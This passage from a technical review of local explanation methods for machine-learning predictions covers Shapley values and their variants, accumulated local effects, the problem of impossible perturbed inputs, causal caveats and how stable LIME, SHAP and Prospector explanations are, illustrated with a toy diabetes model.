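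### Comparing a patient with similar patients

Background data usually represent a whole population, so Shapley values can be local in that they explain one patient's prediction, but global in that they compare the patient with everybody. Compared with C, a patient with a BMI of 24 gets 0.8 for glucose whether the reading is 127 or 250, because both are above the threshold. The value doesn't show that a small change in glucose could alter the prediction at 127 but not at 250. *VARSHAP* (2025) similarly argues that Shapley values may reflect average effects instead of the model's sensitivity near the patient.

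In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021), Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues proposed giving more weight to background rows that resemble the instance. Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives a row at distance $D$ from the instance a weight of $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A very large $\sigma$ gives the ordinary Shapley values. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the method compares the instance only with near-copies of itself, and the attributions shrink to zero.

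One of their examples is a model of daily bicycle rentals. On a day with a temperature of 0.82, on a scale where the median was 0.50, the ordinary Shapley value for temperature was positive, but the value computed by comparing that day with similar days was negative. This may be because warmer days had more rentals overall (a correlation of +0.47) but not among days within 0.05 of that temperature (−0.08). The second correlation is close to zero, so it is only weak evidence that heat puts people off cycling. Still, both attributions could be right, because a day can be warm enough to attract more cyclists than average but too hot to attract as many as a slightly cooler day.

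The same reversal occurred in a model of Boston house prices. In one district, 18.76% of residents had what the dataset calls lower status. That percentage lowered the predicted price when the district was compared with all districts, but raised it when the district was compared with similar ones.

Choosing $\sigma$ is as difficult as choosing LIME's kernel width. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the attributions over a range of widths, which takes no extra runs of the model because only the weights change. They warn that small neighbourhoods make the estimates more variable where data are sparse, and that ordinary distances can mislead when there are many features. A neighbourhood can also be too uniform to be useful. If patient A is compared only with people like B, who have the same risk, both of A's attributions are zero, which doesn't help a doctor who wants to know why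 A's risk is high.

### Does a fair division explain anything?

The four properties are rules for dividing a total. Kumar and colleagues object that people who ask for an explanation may not want a total divided, and that mathematics can't determine whether they do. Bringing A's glucose down to C's level would leave the score unchanged, or lower it by 0.8 if BMI had already come down. A's attribution of 0.4 for glucose is the average of these two effects. A doctor might think it means that lowering glucose would lower the score by 0.4, but no change to A's record does that.

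Verdinelli and Wasserman raised a similar objection to using Shapley values to measure importance across a whole dataset. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports their argument that the size of a Shapley value doesn't correspond to anything tangible, such as a percentage of variance explained. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) adds that cooperative game theory offers many other ways to divide a total, so using game theory doesn't by itself justify choosing Shapley values.

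A common reply is that Shapley values account for the whole prediction. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) repeats Molnar's suggestion that they may be the only method to deliver a full explanation, because they distribute the entire difference from the average prediction. This is an advantage over single-feature removal, which leaves all of A's 0.8 unexplained. But giving all 0.8 to glucose would account for the prediction just as completely, so the equal split needs a separate argument.

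An equal split may even be undesirable if one feature causes another. If a high BMI had raised A's glucose, it would be reasonable to let BMI join first and receive the whole 0.8. Frye and others propose doing this by averaging only over orderings in which causes come before effects. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the results then depend so heavily on what the analyst already knows about the causes.

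Lundberg and Lee tested whether people find the division natural. They told 30 online workers about a sickness score that is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither, and asked them to divide the credit for a score of 2. The Shapley value is 1 for each symptom. Another 52 workers divided a profit among three men. In both cases, the most common answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with the competing methods. Because the workers were told to divide a total, the study supports Shapley values as a way to do that, but it doesn't address the objection that an explanation should do something else.

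### When the deciding feature scores zero

A stronger theoretical criticism is that a Shapley value can be zero for the very feature that settles the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) was an early statement of it, and Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example. The model has two yes/no features:

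| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The instance to explain is (1, 1). Its output is 1 because $x_1$ is 1, and changing $x_2$ makes no difference. If every combination is equally common, the average output is 0.75. Fixing $x_1$ first raises the average from 0.75 to 1, but fixing it after $x_2$ lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The two effects cancel, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0 and $x_2$ gets 0.25.

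In Merrick and Taly's one-to-one comparisons, $x_1$ gets +0.5 against (0, 0), −0.5 against (0, 1) and 0 against each of the other two possible references, so its average is zero. An analyst who looked at the separate comparisons before averaging them would see that $x_1$ matters. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous model in which the deciding feature scores zero, so the problem isn't limited to models with sudden jumps.

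They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and they call attributions misleading if a relevant feature gets zero or an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. By this definition, the attributions in the example are misleading. But ordinary Shapley values measure what moved the output away from the average, not what guarantees it. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader may take a zero to mean "irrelevant".

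In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, the same researchers, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), argue for keeping Shapley's formula but changing what it divides. In the new version, $v(S)$ is 1 if the values in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. The deciding feature in the example then gets 1 and the other gets 0. Patient A's features get 0.5 each, and B's BMI gets 1. These scores match the idea of relevance, but they always add up to 1, so they no longer show how much the risk changed. For complex models, the software checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so it could miss an exception outside the sample.

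Létoffé and colleagues compared the new scores with SHAP's on 11 datasets, measuring how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Average agreement was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers but close to 0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two sets of scores are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris result. The low agreement elsewhere shows that the choice of definition matters in practice, but not which ranking is more useful to a person.

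Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most important conclusions that rest on SHAP. SHAP's defenders sometimes point to its success, and Létoffé and colleagues quote one paper that mentions its use in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". Reassessment seems right where researchers dismissed a feature because its score was near zero. It is less necessary where they only wanted to know why a prediction differed from the average, provided they chose the right average.

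## Changed inputs that could not occur in reality

All of these methods run the model on altered records, some of which could not describe a real person. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, points out that drawing a partial dependence curve for height from health records means running the model on children who are 6 feet tall. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, show that mixing values from different people can produce a patient whose blood pressure is higher between heartbeats than during them, or somebody who graduated from high school before being born.

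Prospector's scan, LIME's copies of a table row and Kernel SHAP's mixtures of a patient with a background row can all produce inputs that could not occur in reality. Prospector's greyed-out values don't prevent this, since an age of 5 and a height of 170 cm are each possible, but not in the same patient. scikit-learn's documentation page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* warns that with correlated features the calculation will "create absurd data points".

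### Where the training data stop

Training adjusts a model so that its predictions fit the training records. If no record resembles a 170 cm five-year-old, training does not push the prediction for such a child towards any particular value, so the output depends on how that type of model extends the patterns it has learned.

Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed how unrealistic inputs can distort a partial dependence curve. They used 200 artificial data points whose two features were always nearly equal, trained a decision tree to predict $x_1 + x_2^2$, and drew the curve for $x_1$. At low values of $x_1$ the curve was much too high, because it averaged in predictions for points with a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$, where there were no data.

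They then trained a neural network on each of 50 new datasets of the same kind, with some noise added. The networks predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, yet many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The usual accuracy test could not reveal this problem because the test data contained only realistic combinations of feature values.

### Two models that agree on every real child

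Suppose a dataset contains three children, and two models predict their lung capacity in litres:

| Age | Height (cm) | Height model: 0.05 × height − 4.5 | Age model: 0.3 × age − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 140 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 170 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The models make the same predictions for all three children. But if a tool changes the five-year-old's height to 170 cm, the height model predicts 4.0 litres and the age model still predicts 1.0. The child's individual response curve for height is therefore a steep line for the height model and a flat one for the age model.

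The Shapley values differ just as much. The prediction for the fifteen-year-old is 1.5 litres above the three children's average of 2.5 litres. Independent replacement, which ignores the values left in place, attributes all 1.5 litres to height in the height model and to age in the age model.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that any relationship that always holds in the data can be used to make many more models like these. Here, height − 80 − 6 × age is zero for every child, so adding it to a model changes none of its predictions for real children. Adding it to the height model produces a third model that is just as accurate but predicts 64 litres for the tall five-year-old. For the fifteen-year-old, its attributions are +31.5 for height and −30 for age. They add up to 1.5, as they should, but they don't help anyone understand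 the prediction.

### Using only real records

One remedy is to run the model only on real records, as Mase and colleagues do in *cohort Shapley*. This method finds the people who resemble the patient on a chosen set of features and averages the model's predictions for them. A feature's contribution is the change in this average when people must also resemble the patient on that feature. Shapley's formula then averages the contributions over all orders in which the features can be added.

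Patient B in the diabetes example has a glucose of 125 and a BMI of 31. If "similar" means within 5 mg/dL for glucose and 2 units for BMI, requiring similar glucose leaves only patients A and B, and so does requiring similar BMI. The average risk is 0.9 for these two patients and 0.7 for all four, so glucose and BMI split the 0.2 difference and get 0.1 each. Independent replacement, with the same four patients as background data, gave −0.1 for glucose and 0.3 for BMI.

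The drawback is that someone has to define similarity. If glucose readings within 30 mg/dL counted as similar, all four patients would qualify on glucose, and B's attributions would become 0 for glucose and 0.2 for BMI. The exact calculation also doubles in size with each additional feature.

In return, the method needs only a list of predictions, not the model itself. Mase and colleagues used it on COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, even though they could not run it. They could also estimate how important race was to each score, although race was not one of the model's inputs.

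### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu's remedy is to change each value only slightly. A response curve for height moves a five-year-old all the way to 170 cm. *Accumulated local effects* (ALE) instead measures what a small change in height does to people who are already about that tall, and then joins these small effects into one curve. The steps are:

1. Split the feature's range into intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of records.
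2. For each record in an interval, run the model twice, once with the feature at the top of the interval and once with it at the bottom, and subtract the second prediction from the first. Leave the other features unchanged.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the records is zero.

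In symbols, the curve before the final shift is

$$\hat g_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } k} \bigl[f(z_k, x_{i,\setminus j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,\setminus j})\bigr]$$

where $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the ends of interval $k$, $n_k$ is the number of records in it, $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and $x_{i,\setminus j}$ stands for the other features of record $i$.

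For glucose in the toy diabetes model, two intervals with two patients each give:

| Glucose interval | Patients | Change in risk for each | Average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 100 to 125 | B, C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 125 to 140 | A, D | 0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Shifting the curve gives −0.2 at 125 and +0.2 at 140. Adding back the average risk of 0.7 gives 0.5 and 0.9, the same as the partial dependence curve.

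Partial dependence and ALE curves can differ greatly when features are correlated. Apley and Zhu trained a neural network to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather, the month and other features. The partial dependence curve for rentals kept rising with the "feels like" temperature, even above 40°C, while the ALE curve peaked at about 26°C and then fell. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. That is weaker evidence than their artificial examples, where they knew the right answer.

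ALE also takes little compute. It needs two predictions per record regardless of the number of intervals, so a curve for 4,000 patients takes 8,000 predictions, compared with 200,000 for a partial dependence curve with 50 points for the same patients.

ALE produces an average curve for a dataset, so it does not explain an individual patient's prediction. It also requires a feature's values to be ordered, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes that categories usually have no natural order. One workaround is to order them by how similar their records are in the other features.

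Apley and Zhu warn against reading the ALE curve as a forecast of what would happen to one person as the feature moved through its whole range, since changing the feature that far would again create impossible records. The curve can also depend on the data as well as the model. If a model multiplies two jointly normal features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$, the ALE curve for the first feature is $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. The same model therefore gives a U shape if the correlation is positive and a flat line if it is zero.

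ALE's small steps don't solve the problem of the three children either. The ALE curve for height still rises by 3 litres for the height model and stays flat for the age model, because even a small change in height produces a child unlike any in the data. ALE works better when real heights vary at each age, because a small step then stays among realistic records. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) includes standard ALE plots among the methods that still extrapolate.

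### Replacements that fit the other values

Another option, *conditional replacement*, is to draw the replacement from people who share the unchanged values. If the tool keeps an age of 15 and replaces height, it draws a height that is plausible for a fifteen-year-old. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) extended Kernel SHAP in this way in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, after finding that independent replacement can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

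It is hard to know which values are plausible. Only patient B has a glucose of exactly 125, so the four-patient dataset offers no other BMI to pair with that reading. Software must therefore assume a shape for the data, such as a multidimensional bell curve, or train another model to fill in the gaps. Frye and colleagues tried training one model to generate missing values and another to predict the original model's average output directly from an incomplete record. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that the second model is even harder to train than the model it is meant to explain.

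Borgonovo and colleagues propose a way to measure a feature's importance across a dataset with less computation. Their method rescales each feature to follow a bell curve, predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the records and converts the results back to the original scale. For example, a child's new height is the height predicted from the child's other features plus another child's prediction error. They proved that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones, but only if the features are related in a particular way (a "Gaussian copula"), and real data may not meet this condition.

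*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) concludes that all the alternative ways to measure importance require additional computation. Conditional methods generally need a model of each feature given the rest, and errors in that model become errors in the explanation.

### Credit for a feature the model doesn't use

With conditional replacement, the height model and the age model get the same explanation. Knowing either the age or the height of the fifteen-year-old is enough to raise the expected capacity from 2.5 to 4.0 litres, so each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.75 for both models. Height therefore gets half the credit even in the age model, which doesn't use it.

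Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider it a mistake to adjust other features to match the one being tested. They reason that an explanation of a model is about a computer program, whose inputs cause its output, and typing a different age into the program doesn't change the height entered. Lundberg and Lee had treated independent replacement as a convenient approximation to conditional replacement. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent replacement is the right definition and that efforts to improve SHAP by making it conditional are misguided.

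Frye and colleagues reply that independent replacement doesn't reliably show how a model works, because it relies on outputs that training never controlled. They tested independent and conditional replacement on artificial data with 20 features, where 1% of the points were outliers because their first five features didn't match the rest. Their model identified every outlier. They counted an explanation as wrong if those five features didn't get the five largest attributions. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level, because mixing values from different points created new outliers. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. However, the test favoured the conditional method, since Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data and could draw replacements directly from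 it.

In a second experiment, researchers trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained a modified version with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data. When replacement values were drawn independently of the other features, the importance of sex fell to zero in the modified network. When they were drawn conditional on the other features, the explanations for the two networks were similar. Developers can also deliberately build a model that appears harmless when a tool tests it on unrealistic inputs.

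Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether to use conditional replacement depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional replacement gave some credit to BMI, which the model didn't use, because BMI is related to waist size and the other features. This would mislead someone checking how the model works, but it could help someone looking for health measurements associated with death.

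They tested each purpose. For loans, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from independent replacement. This result was guaranteed because the model was linear on the scale they used, and in a linear model a feature's independent Shapley value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. For biology, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group. Conditional replacement found more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had not used.

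Choosing a replacement method by purpose seems sensible, but independent replacement is still unsafe for models that behave erratically outside their training data. A linear model continues in a straight line there, but a neural network may not. When a loan applicant needs to know what a neural network uses, independent replacement gives an explanation based partly on the network's predictions for applicants who could not exist.

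Conditional replacement can also understate a feature's importance. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) explain that if two features carry nearly the same information, redrawing one to match the other hardly changes the prediction, even when the model depends heavily on both. They consider this problem as serious as extrapolation. Their measure uses small steps, as ALE does, and assigns no importance to unused features, but it describes a whole dataset rather than a single prediction.

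Many users never choose a replacement method. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, use independent replacement by default. In a user study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to an even simpler version, which draws each missing value independently of all the others. Clear explanations can still rely on impossible records, which is a reason to check the data for strong correlations before using the simpler version.

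### Restricting Shapley values to realistic inputs

Taufiq and colleagues offer a compromise. Their method, ManifoldShap, draws replacements independently but discards any combination that falls outside the region where real data lie. The value of a set of features $S$ is then

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr]$$

where $x_S$ are the patient's values for the features in $S$, $X_{\bar S}$ are independent draws for the others, and $Z$ is the realistic region. A separate classifier decides which combinations belong to $Z$.

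One test of ManifoldShap, a compromise between independent and conditional replacement, used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that relied only on the first. Independent replacement ranked the first feature higher for all 500 test points. Conditional replacement ranked the second feature higher for more than 30% of them, and ManifoldShap did so for 4%. A second test changed the model's output only outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. Independent replacement then ranked the second feature higher for more than half the points, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

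The result depends on how large the region is. A very large region allows almost any input, so the method gives the same result as ordinary independent replacement. For the three children, the strictest region contains only the three real combinations of age and height. ManifoldShap then gives 0.75 to each feature, as conditional replacement does, so the unused feature gets credit again. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes less faithful to what the model uses when the realistic region is thin. *RelShap* (2026) adds that the explanations may depend on the quality of the classifier. Mase and colleagues doubt that any classifier can reliably identify where realistic data end.

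### Changing an input is not treating a patient

Even when a changed input is realistic, the result describes only the model. Prospector's impactful change for patient D is to lower glucose from 140 to 125, which reduces the predicted risk from 0.9 to 0.1. Many people have a glucose of 125 and a BMI of 26, so the altered record is plausible. But the drop in predicted risk isn't evidence that treatment would help D, because the model learned only that people with lower readings develop diabetes less often, not what happens when a doctor lowers someone's reading.

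Britton describes a well-known case in which a model of pneumonia patients associated asthma with lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors knew this and treated asthmatic patients aggressively, so those patients did better. If an analyst added asthma to a patient's record, the predicted risk would fall. Zhu and Apley give the example of sailors and scurvy. Eating citrus fruit predicted less scurvy, but boiled citrus juice didn't prevent it, because boiling destroys vitamin C. A model given only the amount of citrus each sailor consumed could not have distinguished fresh fruit from boiled juice.

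Researchers often call independent replacement "interventional" because it intervenes on the program's inputs, but the term can mislead. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that this approach ignores causal relationships between the features in the real world. For example, a treatment that reduces BMI may also reduce glucose, but changing BMI in the record leaves glucose unchanged. The paper's own method also changes the other features, using a causal diagram that the analyst must supply.

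*CAS* (2026), which proposes a score for the effects of real interventions, lists the assumptions such a score needs:

| Assumption | What it means for glucose |
|---|---|
| Well-defined intervention | The analyst specifies the action, such as a particular drug at a particular dose. "Lower glucose" is too vague, because diet, exercise and insulin may have different effects. |
| Consistency | Patients who actually received the treatment had the outcome that the analysis assigns to it. |
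| Conditional exchangeability | Among patients with the same recorded features, those who received the treatment and those who didn't would have had the same average outcome if all had been treated alike. |
| Positivity | Every relevant type of patient had some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. |
| Interference | The analyst states whether treating one patient can affect another. This matters more for vaccines than for diabetes drugs. |

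The pneumonia records violate exchangeability if they omit how aggressively doctors treated each patient. A randomized trial achieves exchangeability by assigning treatments by chance. Positivity fails if no patient of a certain type ever received the drug, because the data then can't show its effect on such patients. This is closely related to the problem of the tall five-year-old. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* observes that studies rarely state the assumptions that would make attributions causal, and that these assumptions hold even less often.

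## Why explanations differ between neighbouring points

Patients A and B have the same BMI and the same predicted risk of 0.9. Their glucose readings, 127 and 125 mg/dL, differ by less than 2%. But with C's values as the reference, A's Shapley values are 0.4 for glucose and 0.4 for BMI, while B's are 0 for glucose and 0.8 for BMI. A doctor seeing both patients would get two different explanations of the same score, even though all the records involved are realistic.

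*Neighbouring-point stability* is how little an explanation changes when the instance changes slightly. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed a way to measure it and gave two reasons for wanting it. The first is that an explanation that holds around a point should stay roughly constant there. The second is that a person can use the explanation to guess what the model will do with similar inputs only if it does.

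### Change in the explanation per unit of input

Their measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and takes the largest result among nearby points:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of attributions for the instance $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. This is a *local Lipschitz estimate*. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and the estimate is that multiple for this neighbourhood. A value of zero means the explanation doesn't change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no threshold for a good value and use the numbers only to compare methods.

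Between A and B, each attribution changes by 0.4, so the explanations are $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.57$ apart. If 20 mg/dL of glucose counts as one unit, the inputs are 0.1 apart and the ratio is about 5.7. Other units and other pairs of patients with a BMI of 31 give very different ratios:

| Glucose readings (mg/dL) | Ratio if 1 mg/dL is one unit | Ratio if 20 mg/dL is one unit |
|---|---|---|
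| 127 and 125 | 0.28 | 5.7 |
| 126.5 and 125.5 | 0.57 | 11 |
| 126 and 125.9 | 5.7 | 113 |
| 126 and 125.99 | 57 | 1,131 |

The two explanations are the same in every row, and only the distance between the patients changes. Because the model jumps at 126, the ratio grows without limit as both patients approach that threshold. B isn't A's worst neighbour, because a patient with a glucose just under 126 gets the same explanation as B but is only half as far from A. A's estimate is therefore about 11. For a patient with a glucose of 130, a radius of 0.1 doesn't reach the threshold, so the estimate is zero if only glucose varies.

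Categorical features can't be changed by tiny amounts, so for these Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search only among real records within the radius. If the four example patients are the whole dataset, A's only neighbour is B, and A's estimate is 5.7.

### The original experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola began with artificial two-feature data. LIME and SHAP both gave stable explanations for a linear classifier. For a small neural network, their explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring points, and the two tools often disagreed with each other.

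They then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on standard tabular datasets, and searched for each test point's worst neighbour within a distance of 0.1. (The text gives 200 test points per dataset, but a caption gives 100.) Each step requires a new explanation, so they allowed only 40 steps per point for LIME and SHAP. For one record in the Boston housing data, the search found a barely altered copy whose explanation was considerably different. For the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, they used a logistic regression and compared only the records of real people, about 600 in total.

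A random forest has many thresholds, and its ratios have no upper limit near any of them, as in the toy model. The size of the estimates is hard to interpret because it partly depends on how close the search came to a threshold in 40 steps. Comparing two tools on the same forest is more informative.

For images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven methods on a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Adding faint noise to a digit barely changed the predicted probability, but it changed some explanations dramatically, especially those from LIME and occlusion. LIME was the most sensitive across 100 digits, which they attribute to its use of a few whole patches of the image. They also altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a second network's probability for "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the saliency map explaining the prediction looked remarkably different.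 Saliency maps use the network's *gradient* (how steeply the output changes with each input) and involve no perturbation. Gradient methods can therefore also be unstable, although they were more stable than LIME and SHAP overall.

### Later measurements disagree

In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) measured both stability and accuracy on 20 tabular datasets. They chose logistic regression and naive Bayes models because the logarithm of the predicted odds is a sum with one term per feature, and they used those terms as the true importance scores. They tested LIME, SHAP and *local permutation importance*, which replaces one feature's value with values from other records and averages the change in the output.

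| Method | Lipschitz estimate, logistic regression | Lipschitz estimate, naive Bayes | Rank correlation with true scores, logistic regression | Rank correlation with true scores, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.17 | 2.62 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Local permutation importance | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

SHAP was the most stable method but ranked the features least accurately. LIME was the least stable, but it came closest to the true scores on a measure that compares the scores themselves instead of their order. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy are separate properties. However, their neighbours were not very close, because they created the three for each instance by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to features that mostly had a standard deviation of 1.

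SHAP scored lowest of the three methods compared in *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025). They explained a neural network's prediction for a record and for up to 100 similar records with the same predicted class, then averaged the rank correlations between the explanations. A score of 100% means that the order of the features never changes. DeepLIFT, the third method, works backwards through the network and can't be used without access to it.

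| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 18% | 14% | 85% |
| Bank marketing | 33% | 10% | 79% |
| Home-equity credit | 23% | 9% | 84% |
| Breast cancer | 56% | 17% | 98% |
| White wine | 54% | 36% | 93% |

LIME looks much more stable in Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), *ABLE*. They added slight noise to a record, listed the five most important features before and after, and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either. LIME averaged 0.88 over 18 neural networks. On the census income data, where Vascotto and colleagues gave it 18%, it scored between 0.88 and 1.00.

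The networks and the noise differed between these two studies, but the choice of measure probably matters more. A rank correlation covers every feature, including unimportant ones that swap places whenever their near-zero attributions change, while a top-five list ignores swaps lower down. A claim that LIME or SHAP is unstable therefore means little without the measure used. But even a top-five list can be unstable. LIME scored only 0.31 for one network trained on forest cover records.

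### The model, the tool or chance

The explanations for A and B differ because the model responds differently to changes in the two records. Replacing A's BMI with 24 leaves the score at 0.9, but the same replacement lowers B's score to 0.1. Anyone who doubts a difference between two neighbours can check it this way with a couple of extra predictions.

In other cases the model treats both neighbours alike and the tool changes its procedure. LIME's default binning can do this. Suppose a simpler model looks only at glucose, giving a risk of 0.9 from 126 upwards and 0.1 below, and LIME splits the glucose readings at 100, 118 and 131. Two people have readings of 117 and 119. Their risk is 0.1, and changing their glucose to any given value would have the same effect on both. But LIME compares copies that stay in the person's own quarter of the data with copies that leave it, and these two people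 are in different quarters. If readings are spread evenly within each quarter, the results are:

| | Glucose 117 | Glucose 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own quarter | 100 to 118 | 118 to 131 |
| Average risk of copies inside it | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Average risk of copies outside it | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Attribution | −0.37 | +0.04 |

The sign flips even though the model's nearest threshold is 7 mg/dL away. Explanations from methods that compare a patient with similar people can also change abruptly when one more record counts as similar.

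This problem may show up in the figures from Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, who explained the log odds of a logistic regression. The log odds are a weighted sum of the features, so a given change in a feature has the same effect for everybody. Yet LIME's estimate was about 13 times SHAP's. The model can't account for that gap, which leaves LIME's binning and random sampling as the possible sources.

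The effects of random sampling can be mistaken for either of the other causes. LIME and Kernel SHAP usually explain a prediction from random samples, so their attributions vary a little between runs on the same input. If an attribution varies by 0.002 between runs and two inputs are 0.0001 apart, that variation alone gives a ratio of 20 between the change in attribution and the distance between the inputs. A search for the largest ratio will tend to pick such pairs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not report how much LIME's explanations changed when they reran it on an unchanged input, so some of the instability they found may be noise.

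Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared the effect of rounding a feature with the effect of rerunning the explanation tool. Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then rounded every age to the midpoint of a range before passing it to the model. With three ranges, this changed ages by 6.4 years on average. Patel explained the same 120 predictions with exact and with rounded ages, and divided the typical change in the attribution for age by the typical change between two runs with exact ages. A ratio above 1 means that rounding changed the attribution more than rerunning the tool did.

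| Age ranges | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

The three widest ranges were the only ones where rounding clearly affected LIME's explanations more than rerunning did. Without the comparison with reruns, all six changes would have looked like effects of rounding. Patel switched off LIME's own binning, which would otherwise have grouped the ages in both conditions. The results below 1 show that a user who compared two ordinary runs of LIME could not have told the effect of rounding from noise. They don't show that rounding had no effect, because Patel used the same random draws for exact and rounded ages but different draws for the reruns.

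Kernel SHAP's attributions did change, but rounding altered the ages in the background data, which serves as the comparison group, as well as the age of the person being explained. The changes therefore don't measure its response to one person's age alone. They affected the size of the attributions more than their order. The three most important features were typically the same before and after rounding, and the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people.

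### Prospector has no noise but can still jump

Prospector's scan uses no randomness or bins, but its ranking can still change completely between neighbouring points. Glucose and BMI both score zero for A, but BMI ranks first for B, with a score of 0.028 by the formula in IBM's patent.

The difference comes entirely from the model. An analyst who opened the two records in turn would see BMI at the top of one screen and at the bottom of the other, but nothing would indicate that the records differ by 2 mg/dL of glucose. The glucose bars would not help, because both are a single colour.

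The Lipschitz estimate would barely reflect this. A change of 0.028 over a distance of 0.1 is a ratio of 0.28, a twentieth of the ratio for the Shapley values, because the patent's formula happens to produce small numbers. Comparing rankings would be a better test for a tool whose output people use as a sorted list.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of Prospector's stability. Local permutation importance is the closest method with published figures, since it also changes one feature at a time and uses values from other records. It was nearly as stable as SHAP for logistic regression and about half as stable for naive Bayes. But it averages over all the replacement values, whereas Prospector picks the single best one, so Prospector's scores could well be less stable.

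### Should an explanation be stable when the model isn't?

Many studies count it against an explanation method when similar inputs get different explanations. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object that the model may have reached the same answer in a different way, in which case a faithful explanation should change. They criticise, among others, ExplainFooler, a program that rewrites sentences to alter their explanations without altering the predicted class. Its developers found that changing fewer than 10% of the words reduced the rank correlation between explanations by over 20%, and concluded that LIME and a gradient method were fragile.

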